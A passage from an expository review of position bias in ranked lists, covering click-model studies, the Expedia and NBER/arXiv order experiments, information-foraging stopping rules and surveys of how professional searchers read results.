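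Baidu's users were unlikely to be indifferent to position, given how closely the four curves agreed. A more plausible explanation is that the experts and the users wanted different things, since users may want something specific to their situation. The test data also differed considerably from the training data. Only about 13% of the experts' queries appeared in the sample of clicks, and the experts rated results from as low as rank 1,000, while the clicks came from the top ten. Experts' ratings may therefore be a poor test of whether a correction works.

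The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four assume the position-based model. If Baidu's users trusted high-ranked results more, all four examination curves would include the effect of that trust. Baidu did not move results at random either. The researchers think items changed rank because Baidu's software responded to circumstances missing from the data, and those circumstances may also have affected the clicks.

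Ma later matched the experts' ratings more closely on the same data by learning from how far down the list people went instead of which results they clicked. This suggests that the logs contain information about relevance that models of individual clicks miss, possibly because people's decisions to continue depend on what they have already seen.

### How much data a small team would need

A search engine can collect thousands of placements in minutes, but a team of ten reviewers can't. Suppose reviewers open items 40% of the time at one rank and 20% of the time at another, so that the true ratio is 0.5, and the team wants to measure it to within 0.1. If *n* is the number of items placed at each rank, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

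ratio × √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n* × *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n* × *p*₂)]

which here is 0.5 × √(5.5/*n*). A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. Setting that margin to 0.1 gives an *n* of about 530 placements at each rank. Halving the margin to 0.05 would take four times as many, about 2,100.

Rare outcomes need far more data, which matters for queues with low prevalence. If the team counted items that reviewers marked for follow-up, and the rates were 4% and 2%, the team would need about 7,000 placements at each rank to get the same margin.

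The time this takes depends on the design. If ten reviewers each work through one queue a day and the team shuffles the top ten items in every queue, each queue provides one placement at each of the ten ranks, and the team would need 53 working days to reach 530 placements at each rank. Swapping only one neighbouring pair per queue changes the ranking less and suits a large company, but it is probably impractical for a small team. The team would have to divide its queues among nine pairs and would need nearly 4,800 queues, or about 480 working days.

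Comparing broad bands of ranks is quicker. If the team randomly swapped items between ranks 1–20 and ranks 41–60, each queue would provide 20 placements in each band. Then 27 queues would be enough if the placements were independent, but they aren't, because one person reads the whole queue on one day.

Differences between reviewers are a more serious problem. If every reviewer gets items at both ranks, someone who opens a lot of everything has little effect on the ratio. But some reviewers may read evenly while others concentrate on the top, so their ratios differ. If these individual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.15, ten reviewers add a standard error of 0.15/√10 = 0.047, and a margin of 0.1 allows a total standard error of only 0.051. The team would then need about 3,900 placements at each rank instead of 530. With 20 reviewers it would need about 930, and with five, no number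 of placements would be enough. The team needs these larger numbers if it wants to learn about reviewers in general, but roughly 530 is enough if it only wants to describe its current members.

The team must also decide which items it can move without doing much harm. For the analyst with time to read 60 of 400 reports, swapping ranks 5 and 40 only delays a report by a few hours, but swapping ranks 50 and 70 changes which of the two reports gets read. Swaps within the first 60 can't measure examination if the analyst opens them all. They can show whether the analyst marks the same report "pursue" more often when it ranks higher, although random swaps alone don't separate the effect of trust in the ranking from the effect of tiredness.

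## Order effects in recommendations, shops and reading lists

The order of a list affects what people click, and also which hotels they book and which papers researchers cite. It affects bookings and citations mostly by changing what people open. An item at the top may do well because people start there, or because they believe the list is ranked by quality. Researchers have begun to separate these two reasons by studying lists whose order was random, false or an accident of timing.

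This distinction does not quite match the one between examination bias and trust bias, because someone who believes high-ranked items are better may both judge them more generously and stop reading sooner.

### Hotels in random order

The travel website Expedia labels its default order of hotels "Recommended". In an experiment between November 2012 and June 2013, it showed some customers this order and others a random one. Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches in *The Power of Rankings*. About a third of them showed hotels in random order. The first page listed 27 hotels on average, with their prices, star ratings and review scores. Customers could click a hotel to see more pictures and reviews, and then book it.

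The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely customers were to click or book a hotel in each group of ranks than one at rank 21 or below when hotels were listed in random order. The figures are adjusted for the hotels' visible features.

| Rank | Chance of a click | Chance of a booking after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| 6–10 | +2.7 | −0.1 |
| 11–15 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
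| 16–20 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Rank strongly affected which hotels customers opened, but had no detectable effect on whether they booked a hotel once they had opened it. When hotels were listed in random order, about 6.7% of clicks led to a booking. The margin of error for ranks 1 to 5 is about half a percentage point, so the experiment rules out a large effect on booking after a click, but not a small one. Hotels near the top still got more bookings in total, because more people opened them.

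In Expedia's own order, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. They probably got more bookings per click because Expedia had put the hotels people wanted at the top, though those data alone could suggest that a high rank makes people more willing to book.

If customers did trust the order, they apparently stopped relying on it once they saw the hotel's own page. This is plausible, because customers learn far more about a hotel from photographs and reviews than from its rank. However, people who click a hotel at rank 25 may be choosier than people who click the first one, or may have seen something in the listing that particularly appealed to them. Such differences could hide a small effect of trust.

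Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data omit customers who left a randomly ordered page without clicking. It also oversampled searches that ended in a booking, which rules out comparing total bookings under the two orders.

Ursu then tried to find out why people clicked near the top. Expedia often filled the fifth slot with an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount, which pushed the fifth hotel down to the sixth slot without changing the order of the hotels. Customers were about 2 percentage points less likely to click that hotel when the advertisement was there. Ursu concluded that people click lower hotels less because reaching them takes more effort, not because they expect those hotels to be worse.

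This test is less convincing than the main result. Customers who believe that higher is better probably judge a hotel by its position on the page, counting the advertisements above it. Some may also have clicked the advertisement, but the data do not include those clicks. Only about 7% of the randomly ordered pages lacked these advertisements, so the comparison group was small.

Ursu also estimated the effect of rank in dollars, using a model in which each lower position adds to the cost of looking at a hotel. The average effect was $2.64 per position in the dissertation and $1.92 in the 2018 article. Earlier estimates, from data without a random order, were as high as $35.

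### Telling people that the order is random

Expedia's customers could not know that their list was in random order, so they may still have believed that the top hotels were better. In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) addressed this by telling some people that the order was random.

In one experiment, 961 people in the US chose from lists of ten imaginary products. Each product was worth the sum of two bonuses. The first was visible in the list and averaged 20 points. The second averaged 40 points, varied more, and appeared only when a participant clicked the product, which deducted one point. Participants did this ten times, with new products each time, and were paid according to their points.

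One group saw products in random order and knew it was random. A second group also saw a random order but wasn't told. A third group usually saw products with a high hidden bonus near the top, and wasn't told how the products were ordered.

All three groups opened products near the top more often. In both random groups, moving a product down one place deterred people about as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus, compared with 0.55 points in the sorted group. So a little over half of the sorted group's effect appeared even among people who knew the order meant nothing. They may have wanted to avoid scrolling, or been in the habit of reading from the top.

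The rest of the effect came from experience. The groups behaved alike in the first round, but as the rounds went on, people in the sorted group got better at finding products with high hidden bonuses. They were right to believe in the order, and they earned slightly more than the others.

The two random groups behaved alike throughout, so participants don't seem to have started out expecting the top product to be better. That is surprising if people trust search engines as much as the Cornell researchers first thought, but these products were just pairs of numbers on a researcher's web page, and participants had no Google or Expedia to trust. Fong and colleagues also acknowledge in an online appendix that a real product's visible and hidden qualities often go together, whereas in their experiment the two were unrelated.

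In a second experiment, the order became random partway through, and participants weren't told. Those who had learned that the top products were better kept favouring whatever was at the top for several more rounds. Researchers who secretly randomize the order in a short experiment can therefore mistake the effect of a belief left over from the old order for the effect of the effort needed to look further down. This weakens Ursu's conclusion that effort alone explains the clicks, but not the finding that rank had little effect on bookings after a click.

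The reason people click on the top products matters when a company starts to put worse products there, perhaps because they are more profitable. If people click there to save effort, they will keep doing so, but if they click because the top products used to be better, they will eventually learn to look elsewhere. Fong and colleagues estimated how much shoppers would lose if the two worst products moved to the top. A model based on a short experiment predicted that shoppers would lose 3.3% of the value they got from shopping, while a model that allowed for learning predicted 0.84%.

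### A popularity chart turned upside down

A popularity chart also carries information, but that information comes from other people's choices. If the chart is wrong, people who follow it can make it come true. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested this in an online music market where 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. The researchers inverted the displayed popularity, so that the real favourites appeared to be the least popular songs and the least popular songs appeared to be hits.

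For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs in total, and a song's popularity became a poorer guide to its appeal.

Differences in how many people try each song would explain this pattern. Suppose 100 people try a song at the top of the chart and 10 try one at the bottom. If a fifth of the top song's listeners download it and half of the bottom song's listeners do, the top song gains 20 downloads and the bottom one gains 5. The better song falls further behind, even though everyone who tries it judges it fairly. It can recover only if it is good enough to make up for its small audience, or if some listeners ignore the chart and seek it out. Total downloads fall because most people spend their time on songs they don't like much.

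This experiment can't separate the effect of a song's position from the effect of other people's opinions, because listeners who see where a song is in the chart also see what others supposedly thought of it. It does show why an error in a ranking may last when the ranking is updated using the behaviour it influences. In the hotel experiment, by contrast, the random order did not depend on what earlier customers had clicked.

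### Economists and a weekly email

A weekly email from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, provides a good test of whether these effects extend to specialists. Specialists might resist them because they know their subject and have a professional interest in finding the best material. Every Monday the NBER sends a list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. During the period studied, the order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, which had almost nothing to do with quality.

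Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, compared papers within the same week's list. The lists for 2013 and 2014 had 7 to 45 papers each, and 20 on average. The first paper got about 39% more views, 34% more downloads and 31% more citations than other papers (converted from log-scale regression coefficients of about 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27). The citation estimate is much less certain than the other two, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to nearly 70%.

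Feenberg and colleagues also fitted a model in which views and downloads decline gradually down the list, by about 1% per place. The table gives the advantage of the first and last papers on top of that decline, using the same approximate percentages. Academic subscribers are those with a ".edu" email address.

| Measure | All subscribers | Academic subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the first paper | +34% | +28% |
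| Views of the last paper | +16% | +19% |
| Downloads of the first paper | +31% | +26% |
| Downloads of the last paper | +23% | +22% |

Academics favoured the first paper only slightly less than subscribers in general did. The second paper had no clear advantage. The last paper had no clear advantage in citations either, although Feenberg and colleagues had reported one in an earlier version from 2015.

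The true effect of coming first may be larger than measured. About half of the subscribers received only papers on topics they had chosen, so a paper that was fifth on the full list may have been first on theirs. The researchers could not match readers to these shorter lists, which makes the comparison between ranks less precise.

The last paper's advantage suggests that readers were not relying only on a belief that the list ran from best to worst, since that belief would lead them to expect the last paper to be the weakest. The end of a list stands out and is easy to find again, which may explain the advantage.

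### Physicists and a daily announcement

Physicists and astronomers follow new research through arXiv, an online archive that announces each day's papers in a list with full abstracts. In the early 2000s, only the first two entries fitted on a typical screen. Papers appeared roughly in the order authors submitted them after a daily deadline of 4 p.m. US eastern time. Many authors knew this, and submissions jumped in the minutes after the deadline.

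Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, had to separate the benefit of being listed first from the quality of papers whose authors had aimed for first place. They treated first place as deliberate if the paper was submitted within 10 or 20 minutes of the deadline, depending on the field. Other papers reached the top by accident, usually because few authors had submitted early that day or because staff had moved an earlier paper.

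The table compares the median paper in first place with the median paper lower down. The citation figures cover papers announced from 2002 to 2004, and the download figures include papers announced up to early 2007.

| Field | Average papers per day, 2002–2004 | Citations, all first papers | Citations, accidentally first | Early downloads, all first papers | Early downloads, accidentally first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
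| Astrophysics | 30 | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| Particle physics, more mathematical | 13 | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| Particle physics, closer to experiment | 16 | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

Even papers that came first by accident received considerably more downloads and citations. Only 147 astrophysics papers came first this way, so the result is firmer for the first three places combined, where papers placed by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. This is weaker evidence of cause than the NBER study because the papers were not assigned to their places at random, but the results point the same way in three fields.

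The order of this list also gave some information about the papers' quality. In astrophysics, papers submitted just after the deadline had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted later, so authors who rushed to be first apparently knew their papers were good. Some readers opposed randomizing the list for this reason. Physicists who paid more attention to the top may have been following a useful signal, and papers that landed there by accident benefited from that attention.

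Haque and Ginsparg's follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that papers at the end of the list did well too. In the branch of theoretical particle physics closer to experiment, papers that were first by accident and papers that were last both had a median of 12 citations, compared with 6 for those in the middle. Papers from Asia tended to fall in the middle and received fewer citations, but leaving them out did not remove the dip in the middle of the list.

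Nearly a fifth of web readers in particle physics used a page that showed the list in reverse, so they saw the last paper first, which partly explains its advantage. Haque and Ginsparg also suggest that readers' attention lapses in the middle and returns when they can see the end of the list. The last paper in the NBER email still had an advantage even though the email had no reversed version, so reversed lists are unlikely to be the full explanation.

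### Why first place matters to experts

Expertise helps readers judge a paper only once they have noticed it. An economist who opens the Monday email may read a few titles before being interrupted. Feenberg and colleagues think this pattern fits their results best, because the first paper's advantage was much larger than a gradual decline would predict. The advantage also appeared smaller in July and August, when academics may have fewer interruptions, though the difference could be due to chance.

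A minority of readers can produce a large order effect by stopping early. Suppose 1,000 economists open an email listing several papers. All of them read the first title, but a quarter read no further and the rest read every title. If 4% of those who read a title open the paper, the first paper gets 40 views and each of the others gets 30. The first paper gets a third more views, even though nobody thought better of it for being first.

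A short list doesn't prevent this, because the effect depends on whether people finish the list. In the mathematical branch of particle physics, the daily list averaged only 13 papers, yet papers that landed first by accident still got 44% more early downloads. Longer lists may make the effect worse. The first paper got 39% more views on NBER lists of more than 20 papers, compared with about 30% more on shorter lists, but this difference could be due to chance.

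Specialists also have little reason to read every entry with equal care. Several papers on a list may be worth reading, and an economist who misses an important one will probably hear about it later, so missing a paper mainly hurts its authors.

It is harder to explain how one day at the top can affect citations years later, since the archive does not show a paper's original position. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra early readers produce a few early citations, which lead other researchers to find and cite the paper. When several papers would serve equally well as a reference, researchers may choose the one that others already cite. The inverted music chart shows that an early advantage can grow in this way, although nobody has traced the process for these papers.

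After seeing the results, the NBER began randomizing the order of papers in its announcement emails in September 2015. Authors can no longer gain from the timing of a submission, but each email still lists one paper first.

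## Why people stop partway down a list

People stop partway down a list when another item no longer seems worth the time. That depends on what they have found, what the rest of the list seems likely to hold and how easily they can look elsewhere. Theories of stopping explain fairly well how people respond on average to better lists or to searches that take more effort, but they predict poorly where a particular person will stop.

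### Searching as foraging

*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) compares people looking for information with animals looking for food, because both weigh the gain against the effort. *Information Foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) develops the comparison into three kinds of model. Patch models describe how long people stay with one cluster of information, such as a results page. Scent models describe how people guess an item's value from cues such as its snippet. Diet models describe which items people think are worth pursuing.

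The patch models use the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. An animal usually eats the easiest food in a patch first, so it gets less food for each extra minute it stays. According to *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020), it can do best by leaving when its current rate of gain falls below its average rate across the environment, including time spent travelling between patches. A reader should likewise leave a list when the next item would provide less value per minute than the reader's overall average, including time spent starting new searches.

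Suppose each item takes one minute to read, the nth item on any list is worth 1/n, and a new search takes either 3 or 10 minutes. The table shows how much value a reader would collect per hour by stopping at a given depth on every list.

| Items read per list | Total value of those items | Value per hour, 3-minute search | Value per hour, 10-minute search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.00 | 5.45 |
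| 2 | 1.50 | 18.00 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | **18.33** | 8.46 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 17.86 | 8.93 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 17.13 | 9.13 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 16.33 | **9.19** |
| 7 | 2.59 | 15.56 | 9.15 |

With a 3-minute search, the best average is 0.31 per minute. The third item is worth 0.33 and the fourth 0.25, so the reader should stop after three. With a 10-minute search, the best average falls to 0.15 per minute, so the reader should continue through the sixth item (0.17) and stop before the seventh (0.14).

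The best depth also depends on how a list compares with the others. For the reader with the 3-minute search, the best depth would be six items on a single list whose items were all worth twice as much as usual, and one item on a list half as good as usual. But if every list became twice as good, the best depth would still be three, because the alternatives would have improved too.

Readers lose little by stopping at slightly the wrong depth. A reader who always read six items when three would be best would get only 11% less value per hour. People therefore have little reason to find the exact optimum.

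There is some evidence that people stay longer with one source when it takes longer to move to the next. Wolfe, in *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time to move*, reports that the theorem describes human behaviour well in simple laboratory foraging tasks. For example, people stay longer in each berry patch when it takes longer to travel between patches. Wu, Kelly and Sud (2014), in *Using Information Scent and Need for Cognition to Understand Online Search Behavior*, cite a similar result for search, where people whose interface made queries slower to enter made fewer queries and read further down each list.

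Eliassen (2009) asks how a foraging animal could know the average rate of finding food elsewhere, or even measure its own rate when food turns up by chance. Searchers have the same problem. After two poor results in a row, the good ones may have run out, or the next one may be excellent.

### What a page's first impression does

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of scent by controlling how many good results people saw and where. They recruited 48 university staff in varied jobs and got usable data from 47. Each participant did six open-ended tasks that called for several web pages, such as finding out about tattoo removal. Participants typed their own queries, but the researchers had already chosen the results for the first three queries in each task. Nobody reported suspecting this.

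In half of the tasks, the first page had one, three or five relevant results, always at the top. In the other half, it had four, arranged in one of three ways. The table shows what people did after each query. Those who neither tried a new query nor ended the task went on to the second page.

| Ranks of the relevant results | Clicked nothing | Results opened | Average deepest click | Tried a new query | Ended the task |
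|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 0.78 | 2.7 | 78% | 1% |
| 1–3 | 12.8% | 2.02 | 4.1 | 72% | 10% |
| 1–5 | 1.6% | 2.82 | 6.5 | 50% | 28% |
| 1, 2, 5 and 8 | 10.2% | 2.35 | 6.3 | 53% | 23% |
| 1–4 | 11.9% | 2.31 | 4.8 | 54% | 25% |
| 4–7 | 20.2% | 1.95 | 5.7 | 66% | 14% |

People stayed longer on better lists, as the theorem predicts. They spent an average of 62 seconds on lists with one relevant result on the first page, 102 seconds on those with three and 128 seconds on those with five. They also clicked further down the better lists, but partly because the study's design placed relevant results further down in them.

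The position of the mouse pointer roughly indicates how far down the list people looked. Among people who didn't go to a second page, the pointer reached rank 3.4 on average when only the first result was relevant, 4.3 when the first three were, and 4.7 when the first five were. So people went a couple of places past a single relevant result before stopping, but when there were five, many apparently stopped before reaching the fifth.

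People also seem to have judged the page as a whole. They left without clicking anything 42% of the time when only the first result was relevant, but only 20% of the time when the first three results were irrelevant and the next four were relevant. Someone who judged results strictly one by one from the top would be more likely to click on the page with the relevant first result. The participants' comments fit this explanation, since some of them saw a page with few relevant results as a sign that their query was wrong.

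Still, some people gave up when the top results were irrelevant. On pages with four relevant results, people left without clicking about twice as often when the first one was at rank 4 as when two of them were at the top.

People opened a second page of results for only about a fifth of queries, and that share varied little with the quality of the first page. One participant said "it is easier to do a new search", while others saw the second page as just one more click. People who enjoy mentally demanding work turned to later pages less often, perhaps because thinking of a new query bothered them less. Stopping early therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person is careless.

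In *Modelling Search and Stopping in Interactive Information Retrieval*, Maxwell (2019) simulated searchers using times and probabilities for each action drawn from real people's behaviour. When the simulated searchers could glance at a results page and leave before reading any snippets, they found more useful material for their effort, and their stopping points matched those of real searchers more closely. Models in which everyone examines the first snippet may therefore overestimate attention to the top of a page that looks unpromising.

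### Rules of thumb and how well they predict

Because an average rate of gain is hard to calculate, researchers have proposed simpler rules that people might follow. One is to stop after finding enough. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants aimed for three or four relevant documents, and others for five or six. Others stopped when they had both positive and negative views on the topic, when they felt they had spent enough time, or when they lost interest.

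Whether someone has found enough information to stop is a subjective judgement. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people stopped because they believed they had found most of the relevant information, when they had found only 51% to 60% of it.

Another kind of rule is to stop after too many poor results, counted either in total or in a row. Suppose the results are poor, good, poor, good, poor, poor, poor. A searcher whose limit is three poor results in total stops at rank 5, while one whose limit is three in a row stops at rank 7.

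*Searching and Stopping* (Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2015) compared several stopping rules with the behaviour of 48 undergraduates who had 20 minutes per topic to find as many relevant news articles as they could. The researchers reran the students' queries and worked out where someone following each rule would have stopped. They left out rules for stopping once a searcher has found enough, because the students' task had no such limit. The table shows the best setting for each rule and how far its predictions were from the last result each student clicked. The last column, the square root of the error, gives a typical miss in ranks.

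| Stop when ... | Best setting | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor results reach a total | 9 | 244 | 15.6 ranks |
| The list reaches a fixed depth | 13 | 250 | 15.8 ranks |
| Poor results come in a row | 5 | 253 | 15.9 ranks |
| The rate of gain falls below a fixed level | 0.01 per second | 277 | 16.6 ranks |
| A snippet repeats too many earlier words | Half of them | 279 | 16.7 ranks |

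None of the rules predicted individual stopping points well. The average deepest click was at rank 9.6, with a standard deviation of 15.8. Guessing the average every time would therefore give a mean squared error of about 250, and the best rule barely improved on that. The gaps between the top three rules are too small to show which one people use, if they use any single rule.

The foraging rule did worse than a constant guess, but this was a rather crude test of the theory. The rule used the same minimum rate for everyone and applied it after only two results, whereas the marginal value theorem sets the minimum according to each searcher's own average. Under the theorem, a student who had been finding plenty of good articles should have left a mediocre list sooner than one who had found nothing.

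Maxwell later tested the theory while allowing for different rates of gain. 51 people recruited online searched for news articles with two search engines, one of which tried to avoid repetitive results. In some tasks they needed any relevant articles, and in others each article had to add something new. For each combination of task and search engine, Maxwell fitted a curve to the average amount of useful material people had found over time. The best stopping point is where that amount divided by the time spent is highest, as in the worked example.

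| Search engine and task | Documents per query, predicted | Documents per query, actual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, any relevant article | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary, something new each time | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Less repetitive, any relevant article | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Less repetitive, something new each time | 4.4 | 3.0 |

People always opened fewer documents than the theory predicted, by between about an eighth and a third. The theory correctly predicted that when people needed something new each time, they would open fewer documents per query with the less repetitive search engine. But it wrongly predicted that they would open the fewest with the ordinary engine when any relevant article would do. The curves also came from the same people whose behaviour they predicted, which is an easier test than predicting what new people would do.

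Foraging theory did better in a study of a major search engine. Azzopardi, Thomas and Craswell (2018), in *Measuring the Utility of Search Engine Result Pages*, analysed 1,000 popular queries and found that a measure based on foraging matched the ranks and times at which people stopped more closely than common measures of search quality did. This is compatible with the student experiment, because a theory can describe the average behaviour of many people and still be a poor guide to one person's next move.

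Maxwell compared twelve stopping rules, including some based on time, and found that none stood out. Rules that have a searcher stop after seeing too many poor results did well, as did combined rules that have the searcher stop after either finding enough or seeing too many poor results. People's stopping depths clearly varied with circumstances, so the success of a fixed depth in the student experiment probably reflects how hard stopping is to predict more than how people decide to stop.

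### A searcher who learns about the page as she reads

The reader in the foraging example knows how quickly the value of items declines, but the searcher in Ma's model has to learn how good the page is by reading it. She inspects items in order, and each inspection reduces her payoff by a fixed amount. When she stops, she keeps either the best item she found or an alternative she already had, such as a website she knows. Each item she inspects may be the best so far, and it also changes what she expects from the rest of the page.

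She stops when

best option so far − expected value of the next item ≥ required margin

The expected value of the next item is the reader's estimate of the page's average, adjusted for rank because a higher rank suggests a better item. The margin allows for the chance that the next item will be better than expected, and it is smaller when looking takes more effort. In Ma's simplified version, where the reader considers only one item ahead, the margin shrinks as she reads because she becomes surer of the page's quality.

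Suppose items score 50 on average. The searcher's uncertainty about the page's average has a standard deviation of 10 points, and items at a given rank vary around their expected score with the same standard deviation. She expects the first item to score 3 points above the page's average and the second to score 1 point above it. Inspecting an item takes effort equivalent to 1.5 points, and her existing alternative is worth 45. Under the simplified rule, the margin after the first item is about 9.7 points.

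She expects the first item to score 53. If it scores higher or lower, she attributes half of the difference to the page, because she is equally unsure about the page and the item.

| Score of first item | New estimate of page average | Expected score of second item | Best option so far | Lead over second item | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 70 | 10.5 | Stops and keeps the item |
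| 60 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 60 | 5.5 | Reads on |
| 40 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 45 (alternative) | 0.5 | Reads on |
| 20 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 45 (alternative) | 10.5 | Stops and leaves |

The searcher stops and chooses an item scoring 70 because it stands out enough. She also stops if an item scores 20, because it makes the whole page look so weak that she takes her alternative instead. She keeps reading if the score is between about 22 and 68. Mediocre items therefore keep a search going better than excellent or terrible ones, whereas in cascade models a better item can only make stopping more likely. Researchers with a separate measure of quality could check which pattern real searchers follow.

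The third reason for stopping is what Ma calls trust. If a searcher expects the first item to be much better than the second, she won't look further, whatever the first item's score turns out to be. She still inspects the first item, but only to choose between it and her alternative. This differs from trust bias because she judges the first item accurately. Her trust affects only whether she examines the other items, so it would appear in a click log as examination bias.

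A record that someone inspected one item and stopped is consistent with all three reasons, so collecting more such records would not distinguish them. A record of the person's final choice, such as a purchase, would at least show whether they took an item or left for something else.

The model assumes the searcher inspects items fully, one at a time, so it leaves out the glance at the whole page that seems to have mattered in Wu and colleagues' experiment. It also assumes she knows how reliable the ranking is, but real searchers may not.

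### How a better ranking can hide its own errors

The searcher in Ma's model has more reason to stop early when the ranking is more accurate, because the first item is more often good enough to commit to and she is less likely to expect anything better below it. Ma proves that, as long as looking takes some effort and the first item is worth inspecting, she always stops at rank 1 once accuracy passes a certain level short of perfection. Ma calls this a winner's curse because a ranking that accurate no longer produces the evidence needed to improve it.

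Suppose a search engine puts the best item first in 700 of 1,000 searches, and 40% of people read past the top item whether or not it is the best. In the 300 searches where the top item isn't the best, about 120 people look at lower items and might find the better one. The company then improves the ranking so that the best item comes first in 950 searches, and everyone learns to stop at rank 1. Now nobody looks at the better items in the remaining 50 searches. Purchase records might show that some people rejected the top item, but not which lower item they would have preferred.

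The searchers in this example are better off and are making no mistake, but whoever maintains the ranking is missing evidence. Moving a few items at random, as in the experiments that measure position bias, would recover some of that evidence but make the results slightly worse for searchers.

Early stopping can also hide useful items when the ranking is weak. Ma simulated pages of ten items in an order only slightly related to their relevance. The simulated searchers inspected 6.3 items on average, but in 26.3% of sessions they stopped before reaching the item with the highest expected relevance. The simulation doesn't test the winner's curse, which concerns very accurate rankings.

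### When there is no other list

A reader with only one list and a time limit gains nothing by stopping early unless they have another use for the time. In the worked example, a reader with 20 minutes and no other list should read 20 items, even though the last is worth a twentieth as much as the first.

In a web search, a run of poor items is a good reason to try another query, but on a single list it is a weaker reason to stop, because the remaining items may be the only chance of finding something. If one item in 100 matters and the order is uninformative, the first five items will all be unimportant 95% of the time, so a reader who gave up after five poor items in a row would nearly always stop too early.

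The marginal value theorem also applies to how long the reader spends on each item. Each item is a small patch, and the reader should leave it when another minute there would be worth less than a minute on the next one. Suppose the first minute on the nth item is worth 1/n, and each further minute on the same item is worth half as much as the one before. With ten minutes, the best plan is to spend three minutes on the first item, two each on the second and third, and one each on the fourth, fifth and sixth. This yields 3.6 units of value, compared with 2.9 from spending one minute on each of the first ten items.

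Ma's stopping rule would not suit an analyst who reads reports throughout a fixed shift, because each report matters separately and finding a good one is no reason to stop.

A more accurate ranking could still concentrate attention at the top. If value fell more steeply with rank, so that the first minute on the nth item were worth 1/n² instead of 1/n, the best way to spend the same ten minutes would be five on the first item, three on the second and one each on the third and fourth. The reader would open four items instead of six.

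## How professional searchers differ from casual web users

Some professional searchers examine far more results than casual web users do, but the number varies widely by job. Patent searchers and medical librarians typically report examining 100 or more results for one task, while lawyers and recruiters report 20 or 30. Those who examine the most results often work through a whole set of matching documents, so their habits are poor evidence of how they would treat a ranked list.

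### What four professions report

For *Information Retrieval in the Workplace*, Russell-Rose, Chamberlain and Azzopardi surveyed legal researchers, recruiters and healthcare information specialists, many of them librarians. They compared the answers with those from a 2010 survey of patent searchers. The table gives the median answers.

| Profession | People | Results examined | Middle half of answers | Minutes per result | Queries per task | Hours per task |
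|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 108 | 21 | 10–50 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Recruitment | 64 | 30 | 10–100 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Patent search | 81 | 100 | 30–300 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Healthcare information | 107 | 175 | 75–500 | 3 | 15 | 4 |

The number of results that searchers said they examined varied widely within each profession. About a quarter of the healthcare specialists said 75 or fewer, and about a quarter of the recruiters said 100 or more.

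A statistical test across all four groups found no significant difference in the number of results examined (p = 0.22), but a few extreme answers made that test nearly useless. Russell-Rose and Chamberlain report in *Real-world expertise retrieval* that one of the same 64 recruiters claimed to examine 100,000 results. That answer alone accounts for about 1,560 of the recruiters' average of 1,912, so the medians are a better guide.

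These are estimates from volunteers the researchers reached through professional mailing lists, social media, a forum for lawyers and a commercial survey panel. Some of the estimates are hard to reconcile. A lawyer who spent 5 minutes on each of 21 results would need 105 minutes, but the typical legal task took about 20 minutes. The researchers defined a task as ending with a set of results for further analysis, so some of the reading may have come afterwards. Lawyers may also have counted results they only glanced at. Recruiters said they spent 5 minutes on each result, but an earlier eye-tracking study that Russell-Rose and Chamberlain cite found 7 seconds. The longer time may describe a careful reading and the shorter one a first look.

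The figures also cover whole tasks, which usually involve several queries. If lawyers examine 21 results over three queries, they look at about seven per query, and recruiters look at about six, both less than an ordinary page of web results. Lawyers and recruiters may therefore go no further down each list than anyone else.

### Reading the whole set

The same division doesn't work for patent and healthcare searchers, because they combine their queries into one. They mostly use Boolean queries, which join terms with AND, OR and NOT. A librarian looking for studies of acupuncture for hyperactive children might write one line for the disorder, one for the age group and one for the treatment, then ask for documents that match all three. Each document either matches or doesn't, so the results aren't ranked by relevance.

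A searcher who finds 3,000 matches can add a condition and get 300, so much of the decision about how far to read is made before reading starts. The healthcare specialists' median of 175 documents may largely reflect how large they made their result sets rather than where they stopped reading. When someone reads a whole set, its order doesn't affect which documents they see. A reviewer who receives a fixed queue can't control its length in this way.

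Russell-Rose and colleagues explain professional searchers' thoroughness mainly by the consequences of missing something. A patent attorney who overlooks an earlier patent may expose a client to a lawsuit, and a librarian who overlooks an important study may leave clinical policy resting on incomplete evidence. Other people may also check the search. Healthcare specialists often publish their queries with their findings, and a colleague can rerun a Boolean query and see why each document matched. A document's place in a ranking is harder to explain when the ranking depends on a complicated formula.

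Patent and healthcare searchers rated relevance ranking the least important of the search features they were asked about. Russell-Rose and colleagues suggest that these searchers found ranking too opaque and too hard to repeat. A simpler explanation is that ranking is of little help to someone who plans to read every result. Neither explanation implies that these searchers would ignore the order of results if they had time to read only some of them.

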